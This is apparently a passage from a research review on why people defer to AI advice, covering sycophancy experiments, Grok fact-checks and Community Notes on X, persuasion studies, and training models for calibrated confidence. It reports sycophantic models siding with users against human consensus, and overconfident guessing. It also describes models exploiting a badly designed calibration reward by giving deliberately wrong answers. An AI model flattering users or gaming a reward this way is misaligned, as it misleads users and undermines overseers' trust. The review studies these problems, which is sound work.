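*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tested warmth directly. In one experiment, 804 Americans imagined themselves in a personal dispute, such as a quarrel over household chores. Each then read an AI's reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. To vary the tone, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", while keeping the content the same (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the same title).

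The friendly versions had no reliable effect on how right people thought they themselves were or how willing they were to make amends. Tone made only a modest difference to whether people saw the AI as moral. In the 2026 debates, the limited AI seemed more human than the unlimited one, by 7.5 points out of 100, but was less persuasive. Its messages were shorter and contained fewer facts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of manner, but seeming more human clearly didn't make up for the missing content.

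People may instead defer to an AI because they think a machine has no side to take. Cheng and colleagues tested this by giving another 801 people the machine-like replies about personal disputes, labeled as coming from either an AI or a person. People rated the replies as better and more trustworthy when they were attributed to a person, but the replies had about the same influence on their judgments under either label.

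Participants who thought the adviser was more objective were influenced more by its verdict. But the researchers measured this belief rather than manipulating it, so people may have called a reply objective because they agreed with it. In a later experiment, people who chatted with an AI mentioned its objectivity about equally often whether it approved of everything they had done or condemned it. An impression of objectivity is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot's opinion is independent.

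### The same message under different names

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested the effect of a message's stated source separately from its content in an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Participants read a message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI wrote every message, but the researchers said it came from an expert AI model, said it came from a human policy expert, or gave no source.

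The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Messages with an AI label moved support 1.04 points less than those with a human label and 0.11 points more than those with no label, but both differences could be due to chance. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so most had noticed it.

The experiment could have missed a small penalty for AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less movement with the AI label than with the human expert label to 0.80 points more, and older people responded less to the AI label than to the human one. But the results make a large preference for AI unlikely. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, an algorithm label increased the weight people gave to advice by about half, which would be almost 5 points here. Part of the difference between the studies may be that Logg and colleagues'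 human label described ordinary participants, while Gallegos and colleagues' described an expert.

Labels matter more for some other kinds of content:

- In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations.
- *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubt such headlines even when they are true or a human wrote them, because readers assume that the AI did all the work.
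- *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

One explanation for these differences is that labels matter most when people have to take the source's word for something. Readers have to trust that a photographed flood happened or that a headline is true, but they can judge an argument for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it. The crowd estimates in Bogert and colleagues' experiments were bare numbers, which participants could judge only by their own impression and the source. The label did make a difference in those experiments, though in the AI's favour, perhaps because people trust a program to count a crowd but not to report the news.

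### Advice that fits the person

Salvi and colleagues tested whether knowing about someone helps an AI persuade them. They assigned 900 people to debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person had to argue for a given side, against GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then compared how far people had moved towards their opponent's side, using human opponents without personal data as the baseline:

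| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | 15.7% lower | 42.2% lower to 23.0% higher |
| GPT-4 without personal data | 21.9% higher | 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher |
| GPT-4 with personal data | 81.2% higher | 26.0% to 160.7% higher |

The last row means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. This is the only clear difference from the baseline, but it doesn't show that the personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original paper concluded that it did because of a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4 with and without the data again. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so personalisation may have helped a great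 deal or not at all.

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to give a much more precise answer. They personalised the AI's arguments in three ways. Some models received the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it. Others trained on conversations that included such information along with age, gender, politics and other details. In the third method, a second model used these details to choose the most promising of several possible replies. On average, personalisation added less than half a point, and no method added more than one point in any experiment:

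| Change to the AI | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalising its arguments | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in its initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using a second model to pick persuasive replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 one | 3.50 |

The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation increased the effect by about a twentieth. This is better evidence than the debate experiment because its confidence interval is narrow (0.22 to 0.64 points), while the debate experiment's is wide and compatible with an effect this small. The debate format may also have made personal data more useful. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for facts and may have made choosing the right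 argument for the person more important.

Personal fit may still matter despite the small effect, because a chatbot can respond to whatever people type even without personal data. A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Part of that gain may come from answering a person's own objections, although a conversation also has room for more claims. Political arguments may also be a poor test of personal fit, since people care more about individual treatment when they ask about their own health or relationships.

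An AI could also have more influence merely because people think of it as theirs. In the forecasting experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, the "personal" AI showed no such advantage:

| Source of advice | Fitted weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 |

The intervals overlap widely. Averaging each participant's weight on advice instead puts the personal AI between the other two, at 0.41. When participants saw both AIs together, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the organisation's AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. The researchers set all the advice in advance, regardless of who would read it, so the experiment tested a description of personal fit rather than advice that actually suited the participant.

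### When the chatbot agrees with its user

An AI can also fit its answer to a user by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues measured it with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that the poster behaved badly in every case. Eleven language models, tested in 2025, sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Someone who consulted both the forum and a single chatbot would therefore often have found that the chatbot took their side against the human consensus.

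In a live experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, people who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who talked to the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to make amends. In the experiments with imagined disputes, the differences were roughly one and a half to three times as large.

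These gaps don't show how much harm flattery did, because nobody talked to a neutral chatbot. The approving chatbot may have made people more self-righteous, or the disapproving one may have made them doubt themselves. The researchers left out a neutral version partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Even after eight rounds with a chatbot that called their behaviour unacceptable, people rated themselves about 4.2 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale.

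Only the second kind of change is clearly deference. People who came to doubt themselves moved towards an answer they hadn't held, because the chatbot gave it. When the chatbot agreed with people who already thought they were right, they could only become more certain. A sycophantic chatbot also takes its answer from the user, so if the gardener asks, "I'm right to plant the tulips now, aren't I?" and the chatbot says yes, the gardener is following their own opinion.

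The gardener will probably still treat the reply as a second opinion, and the log-odds rule shows how little it may be worth. Suppose a chatbot would be right 90% of the time on a two-option question if it didn't know the user's view, but half of the time it simply repeats that view. It will then agree with 95% of users who are right and 55% of users who are wrong:

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.95}{0.55} \approx 1.7$$

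An independent chatbot's agreement would have a ratio of 9. This chatbot's agreement has a ratio of 1.7, the same as that of an adviser who is right 63% of the time, so it is worth slightly less than the agreement of a single neighbour who is right 65% of the time. Its disagreement keeps its full value, because it disagrees only when it isn't repeating the user's view. It contradicts 45% of users who are wrong and 5% of users who are right, which is again a ratio of 9.

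People don't seem to discount agreement in this way. In the live experiment, they rated the approving chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. That trust could make them more likely to defer later, when they ask the same chatbot about something they have no opinion on. Cheng and colleagues measured trust after a single conversation, so their experiments don't test whether this happens.

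## What do people do outside the laboratory?

Experimenters decide which advisers their participants see and when, whereas in ordinary life people choose whom to ask, and one adviser may answer hours before another. This can be observed on X (formerly Twitter), where readers can get verdicts on the same claim from both a single AI and a human consensus. A reader who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's chatbot, answers in public. The post may also carry a Community Note, a short correction that X displays once enough users with differing views have rated it helpful.

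### How a note gets displayed

Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them. If X simply counted votes, whichever political side had more raters would decide. Instead, as Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain, the algorithm favours notes that win approval from people who have disagreed in their past ratings. Its basic formula predicts each rating from four terms:

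$$\text{predicted rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The first two terms are the average rating and the rater's generosity. The last term is political appeal, where *f<sub>u</sub>* is the rater's leaning and *f<sub>n</sub>* is the note's. The algorithm infers leanings from the ratings alone, but in practice they closely match political ideology. Approval that leaning and generosity don't account for goes into *i<sub>n</sub>*, the note's helpfulness score.

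Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes, and both groups are equally far from the centre. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right finds the first note helpful, while 80% of each side finds the second helpful. A vote count would favour the first note, by 90% to 80%. The algorithm attributes most of the first note's support to politics and predicts that a rater in the centre would give it 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the second. Agreement between the two sides is better evidence than an ordinary majority, because people who usually disagree are less likely to share a mistake.

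It is also hard to get. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance. Contributors can write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but X shows ordinary readers only notes that call a post misleading.

### People usually ask when there is no consensus yet

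Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to a bot from the AI company Perplexity between February and September 2025. Most of the people who asked had no human consensus to reject, so the count doesn't show that people defer to AI over other people.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, looked at 29,294 posts that Grok fact-checked at users' request in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% of the posts had a displayed Community Note. Another 12.3% had notes that X didn't display, and the rest had none.

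Open conflict between the AI and the human consensus was rarer still. Grok rated about 9,800 posts true, or 51.4% of those on which it gave a clear verdict. Fewer than 2% of these displayed a note calling them misleading, so readers could see such a conflict on at most about 200 posts. Some of those may not be contradictions, since a post can be literally true and still mislead.

Speed explains part of the imbalance. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025. Grok typically replied within three minutes, while the first displayed note typically arrived 21 hours after the post. On 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a displayed note, somebody had asked Grok before it appeared. Those early requests don't show that people preferred Grok to a note, because no note was available yet.

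People who ask Grok a question also might not believe its answer. Some tag Grok to mock whoever wrote the post, and an AI model that Wack and Warren used to sort the requests classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Earlier studies put the joking share at 5 to 10%, though they measured it differently. The records also don't show what anyone thought after reading the reply. In Bobek and colleagues' sample of replies, 76.8% of users appeared only once. Many of them had probably asked Grok more often, since the sample didn't include each person's full history, so the figure is weak evidence that people tried Grok and lost interest.

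### How far the verdicts deserve belief

Grok and Perplexity often differ from each other. On posts that both rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one said true and the other false. *@Grok Is This True?* also compares them with professionals on 100 posts:

| Compared with human fact-checkers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok's replies on X | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's replies on X | 57.7% |
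| Other human fact-checkers | 64.0% |

These scores measure agreement rather than accuracy. The professionals disagreed with each other about a third of the time, but much of that disagreement may be over whether a shaky claim counts as false or only partly false. The bots agreed with professionals 6 to 10 points less often than the professionals agreed with each other. Versions of Grok that developers access directly, rather than through X, came closer. Wack and Warren cite newer figures from the same research team, for 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. That gap is only 1.4 points, although the Grok-3 figure may describe the model rather than the bot that answers people on X.

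The lack of identifiable sources is a bigger worry. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link. Most of the others mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Links made people less likely to accept the fictional AI Theta's wrong answers, but most of the Grok answers had none.

### Has Grok drawn people away from Notes?

If people were replacing the consensus with the chatbot, participation in Notes should have dropped after Grok arrived in March 2025. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tested this in a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about online deception. They used data from the three months before the launch to project participation without Grok. Over the next three months, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings were all lower than projected. Renault and colleagues also noticed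 the drop in new notes. They suspect that chatbots are replacing Notes more than adding to it, but say their data can't establish the cause.

A projection of this kind attributes the effects of everything else that changed that spring to Grok. Three months is a short baseline, and Indicator describes Notes as already in gentle decline. The totals may also drop noticeably if a few hundred of the most active authors stop writing, since the top 1% have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

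Bobek and colleagues compared individual posts. If Grok's answers satisfied people's doubts, posts with more questions to Grok should have drawn fewer requests for notes than otherwise similar posts. They found no such link, either for requests or for displayed notes. This weakens the case that Grok is replacing Notes but doesn't rule it out. Posts that alarm people attract both questions to Grok and requests for notes, which could hide some replacement. A contributor who gives up on Notes altogether also stops contributing on every post, so a comparison between posts would miss the change. Grok has probably taken over some of the demand for human fact-checks, but the size of the effect is unknown.

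### Human raters, AI writers

The distinction between the AI and the crowd has since become less clear. In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes, which human volunteers still rate. Indicator put the AI share of helpful notes at about 11% that December and 18% in early January. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, X's own AI writer alone was producing 52% of displayed notes. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, every such note came from an AI. "Human consensus" on X now often means that people who usually disagree have approved a note written by AI.

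How do they treat it? Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker ran an AI writer of their own, which published 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Displayed on the post | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful overall | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Helpfulness score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

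X displayed fewer of the AI's notes, but that comparison is unfair to the AI. The AI could start writing only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. The algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. The last row uses the same raters for both the AI and human notes, which removes most of the problem.

On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties. The AI's note was rated higher slightly more often than the human's (15.8% to 13.2%).

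X tells raters which notes an AI wrote, so the label didn't put them off much, but that doesn't mean it helped. The AI's notes were longer (an average of 36 words, against 27), cited more links and used better-rated sources. Raters may have marked the AI's notes down because an AI wrote them and still preferred them for their quality, but no one tested this by swapping the labels. Raters were more likely to call the AI's notes unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke. These raters are also volunteers who enjoy checking facts, and rating a note as helpful is different from changing one's mind because of it.

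The two systems also rely to some extent on the same models. X's note writer drafts with Grok models, and "@grok is this true?" replies help determine which posts the AI writers see. Grok also influences some human-written notes, and 2.6% of those in Li and Bakker's sample linked to it. A reader who sees a reply from Grok and then a matching note may therefore be getting roughly the same opinion twice. The note still adds some evidence because human raters have assessed it, but less than a fresh investigation would.

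In October 2025, an AI drafted a note falsely claiming that an MSNBC video of a Boston protest was from 2017, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The consensus system worked, since raters never approved the note, but some users could see the draft. Screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it. The people who shared the claim may not have known that an AI wrote it or that nobody had approved it.

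### Do readers act on a fact-check?

There is good evidence that displayed notes change what people do. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another by Chuai and colleagues in which notes roughly doubled the odds that people deleted their own misleading posts. There is no comparable evidence for Grok's replies. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the typical reply got 44 views and no likes, so it could hardly have slowed the spread of a popular post. That reflects where the replies appear more than how persuasive they are, because a note sits directly under the post, where everyone sees it, while a reply is easy to miss in the thread.

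Experiments can put the two in the same place. Hegemann, in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, built an imitation Facebook feed and showed it to 1,450 US Republicans in September 2025. Most of the posts endorsed false statements by Donald Trump. Some carried a fact-check credited to an AI, to other users or to fact-checkers, and some carried none. This is how much each label reduced the share of false posts that people reacted to, shared or commented on:

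| Label | People who engaged with at least one post | All participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Other users | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Fact-checkers | 1.0 point | 1.5 points |

Without a label, the first group engaged with 57.5% of false posts, so the AI label prevented about one engagement in 25. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), an account of the study for general readers, highlights the AI label. That label did reduce engagement more than the one from professional fact-checkers, but its lead over the label from other users was a negligible 0.2 points. The AI therefore tied with human consensus, though only a weak version of it, since participants never saw the "other users" agree. The measure is also crude, because angry comments and likes both count as engagement.

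Republicans may be a special case. Hegemann cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues that found no reliable difference between fact-checking organisations, crowds and AI among Americans in general. The preference can also change over time. In a 2020 study by Yaqub and colleagues, professional fact-checkers did the most to discourage Republicans from sharing false stories, while an AI label made them more inclined to share them.

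Which AI it is can matter more than whether it is one. Republicans ask Grok for fact-checks much more than Democrats do, and the pattern reverses for Perplexity. Renault and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which reading an AI's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew that the fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines. Naming Perplexity caused no such split. People who knew the name were apparently judging Grok partly by the company it keeps, much as they would a newspaper. (Older results were gloomier. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found in work revised in 2024 that fact-checks from an early chatbot didn't help people tell true headlines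 from false ones.)

*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human fact-checkers in an experiment with 291 US adults. Participants' trust depended on how strongly the display made them think of machines as objective and precise, or as lacking human judgment. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) cites research showing that people trust community notes more than bare warning flags mainly because the notes explain what is wrong, rather than because of any special faith in the community that writes them.

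### What people say they trust

Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* mentions a 2025 Reuters Institute survey in which people preferred news sources or fact-checkers to chatbots. This is compatible with more than 1.6 million requests to two bots. A small minority of users can make that many requests, and someone who trusts a newspaper more may still ask Grok about a stranger's post from ten minutes ago because the newspaper hasn't covered it.

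Stated distrust is also a poor guide to behaviour. In a 2019 Pew Research Center poll, 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Yet fact-checkers' labels trailed the AI label by only 1.3 points in Hegemann's feed, and in a 2024 paper, Martel and Rand found that such labels reduce belief in false posts, and sharing of them, even among people who distrust fact-checkers.

In September 2026, Wack and Warren asked 1,000 US adults to guess how often Grok answers "true" when someone asks it to check a claim. The median guess fell between 45% and 54%, and the real figure for clear verdicts was 51.4%. People may have a fair idea of how Grok behaves, or they may have had no idea and picked the middle. In either case, the guesses don't measure how much people trust Grok.

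### Taking a chatbot's advice home

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in which 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice.

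That figure is widely quoted, but the control group's is just as important. Of the people who had chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed advice. It is easy to follow a suggestion to try a new recipe, and easy to tell a researcher that you did. The 16-point gap between the groups is a better sign than the first figure alone that people took the personal advice seriously, though it compares different kinds of advice on different subjects.

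Some people may also have followed advice to do what they were already planning, and the trial had no group that simply thought about their problem for 20 minutes. People were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, and they probably weren't already planning to do those things. But this is only weak evidence that the advice influenced them, because Luettgau and colleagues didn't control how surprising it was.

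People didn't become choosier when more was at stake. More than 60% reported following advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. The researchers see this as a worrying failure to adjust, but following advice about a serious problem is good if the advice is sensible. Their safety filter flagged very few messages, and on review only 0.09% of everything the model wrote was potentially harmful.

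Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 8 percentage points. Personalization also had a small effect in the political persuasion experiments. However, a chatbot that remembers months of conversations has far more information about a person than a questionnaire provides.

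The advice had no measurable lasting benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups felt about the same. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion improves people's mood, or cheerful people act on more suggestions.

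Nobody in the trial took the same problem to a friend, a counsellor or a group of people who agreed, so the 75.6% doesn't show whether an AI has more influence than they do. Earlier research found that people are selective about human advice, and Luettgau and colleagues call their own rate surprisingly high by comparison. But those studies mostly measured how far people shift an estimate within minutes, while this trial asked participants to recall what they had done over several weeks. The participants also talked to GPT-4o because researchers paid them to. People who choose to use a chatbot because they don't want to tell anyone they know may follow its advice more readily, or may only want to talk.

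## Would training models to state calibrated confidence change what people do?

People often have only a chatbot's wording to judge how far to trust its advice. If its stated confidence matched how often it was right, they could follow its most confident answers and check the others. Researchers have made good progress in training language models to state confidence this accurately, but they have rarely tested whether people then accept fewer wrong answers.

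### How to score confidence

Suppose a chatbot answers ten gardening questions, states 90% confidence each time and gets six right. Its confidence is 30 percentage points too high. For a larger set, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. This average is called the expected calibration error. It is 0.30 for this chatbot and 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

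The Brier score for each answer is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The chatbot's ten answers average 0.33. If it had stated 60% each time, they would have averaged 0.24.

No other single figure would have done better than 60%. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected score is

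$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking rules lack it. If the score were the absolute difference instead of the squared one, the chatbot would average 0.48 by stating 60% and 0.40 by claiming 100%. Lower scores are better, so the chatbot would improve its score by exaggerating.

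Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful confidence. As Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out, a model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but gives no clue to which answers are wrong. A more helpful chatbot might state 80% on five of the ten questions and get four right, then state 40% on the other five and get two right:

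| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Mean Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Discrimination is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

### Why models sound too sure

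*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight (downloadable) models on 142 factual questions, asking each one both in full and with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the name Geronimo. When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they answered, nearly always without mentioning the gap, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

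Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but the models hedged so rarely that their wording had a discrimination score of only 0.56. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this overconfidence by looking at two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text, and it will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But its probabilities tend to be well calibrated at this stage. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before the second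 stage and matched it less well afterwards.

In the second stage, developers train the model to give answers that people like and that score well on tests. Both goals can encourage overconfidence. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not the answers are correct, and automated graders trained on such ratings tend to favour certainty over accuracy.

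Tests have a similar effect. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average mark for answering is then

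$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering.

Kalai and colleagues show why guessing raises scores on the usual tests, but they did not test whether changing those tests would make chatbots less overconfident with ordinary users. Human raters' preferences would still encourage overconfidence.

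Some current rankings do penalise guessing. The AA-Omniscience index, on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and deducts nothing for declining to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of questions correctly and scores 46. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 gets about 22% wrong and declines about 10%, so it gives a wrong answer about twice as often as it declines to answer.

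The index measures whether a model answers, not how confident it says it is. Scale Labs uses models' stated confidence to calculate their calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, but ranks them by accuracy. A developer who wants to top the ranking therefore has little reason to improve calibration.

### Training a model to state its confidence

The simplest method is to show a model examples of answers with suitable confidence attached. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans did this in 2022 with GPT-3 and mathematics problems, basing the confidence in the examples on the model's average accuracy. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3's stated confidence became generally well calibrated and stayed reasonable on questions unlike the examples.

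More recent results are less encouraging about unfamiliar tasks. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained two models on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia. Both calibration and discrimination improved, but training on one kind of confidence task helped only to a limited extent with others. Training on several kinds at once produced broader gains.

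A single percentage suits a short answer, but a chatbot's paragraph may contain a dozen claims. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore judge a paragraph by its effect on a reader. If someone reads it and then estimates the probability of an answer to a related question, those estimates should be calibrated. Their method has four steps:

1. A small model, Llama 2 7B, writes eight paragraphs in response to the same request.
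2. A second model combines them into one paragraph and turns their agreement into confidence. If six of the eight name *Treasure Island*, for example, the combined paragraph might give that answer a 75% chance.
3. The small model trains on many such paragraphs until it can write them itself.
4. The small model then goes through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A simulated reader uses only the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives the right one.

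Logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes misleading paragraphs. A paragraph scores −0.29 if it leads the reader to give the right answer a 75% chance, but −3.00 if it leads the reader to give that answer a 5% chance.

On trivia questions, the simulated reader's calibration error was 0.11 with the model trained to state calibrated confidence, compared with 0.37 with a version trained only to be accurate. On biomedical questions, which were unlike the training questions, the errors were 0.34 and 0.62. That is a large improvement, but an average gap of 34 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still far too wide for medical advice.

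People also judge confidence from tone and detail. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) took this into account when training models in *LACIE*. A model answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A second model, acting as a listener, accepted or rejected each reply with the answer blanked out, so it had to judge mainly by how sure the reply sounded. Training gave the highest rank to right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, followed by right answers that it rejected, and then wrong answers that it accepted.

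With the simulated listener, the discrimination score of one small model, Mistral-7B, rose from 0.54 to 0.74. The model also declined about 25% of questions, up from 1%, although none of its training examples showed it declining. When it was right, it sometimes became more assertive. For example, it answered "December. Duh." with 100% confidence when asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, build the Brier score into the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence *q* as well, and subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. A right answer at 90% confidence then earns 0.99, while a wrong one costs 0.81. On average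 the reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If the model states its confidence honestly, the last term disappears, leaving *p*². This is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model still gains by giving its best answer.

A logarithmic penalty would not work here because it could reward wrong answers over honest attempts. A model with a 50% chance of being right would score −0.19 on average by stating 50% confidence, but it could score 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

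Damani and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They removed some of the necessary facts so that the model had good reason to be unsure. Then they tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets:

| Reward during training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
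|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, the usual reward made calibration worse than before training, while the Brier penalty roughly halved the error.

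*RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from the reward, but uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models can exploit a badly designed reward and lose accuracy, mostly on harder questions.

This could happen if the Brier penalty were tripled. An honest model with probability *p* of being right would then score *p*(3*p* − 2) on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below two in three. On those questions, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero. Its confidence would then be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would be useless.

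### Did people accept fewer wrong answers?

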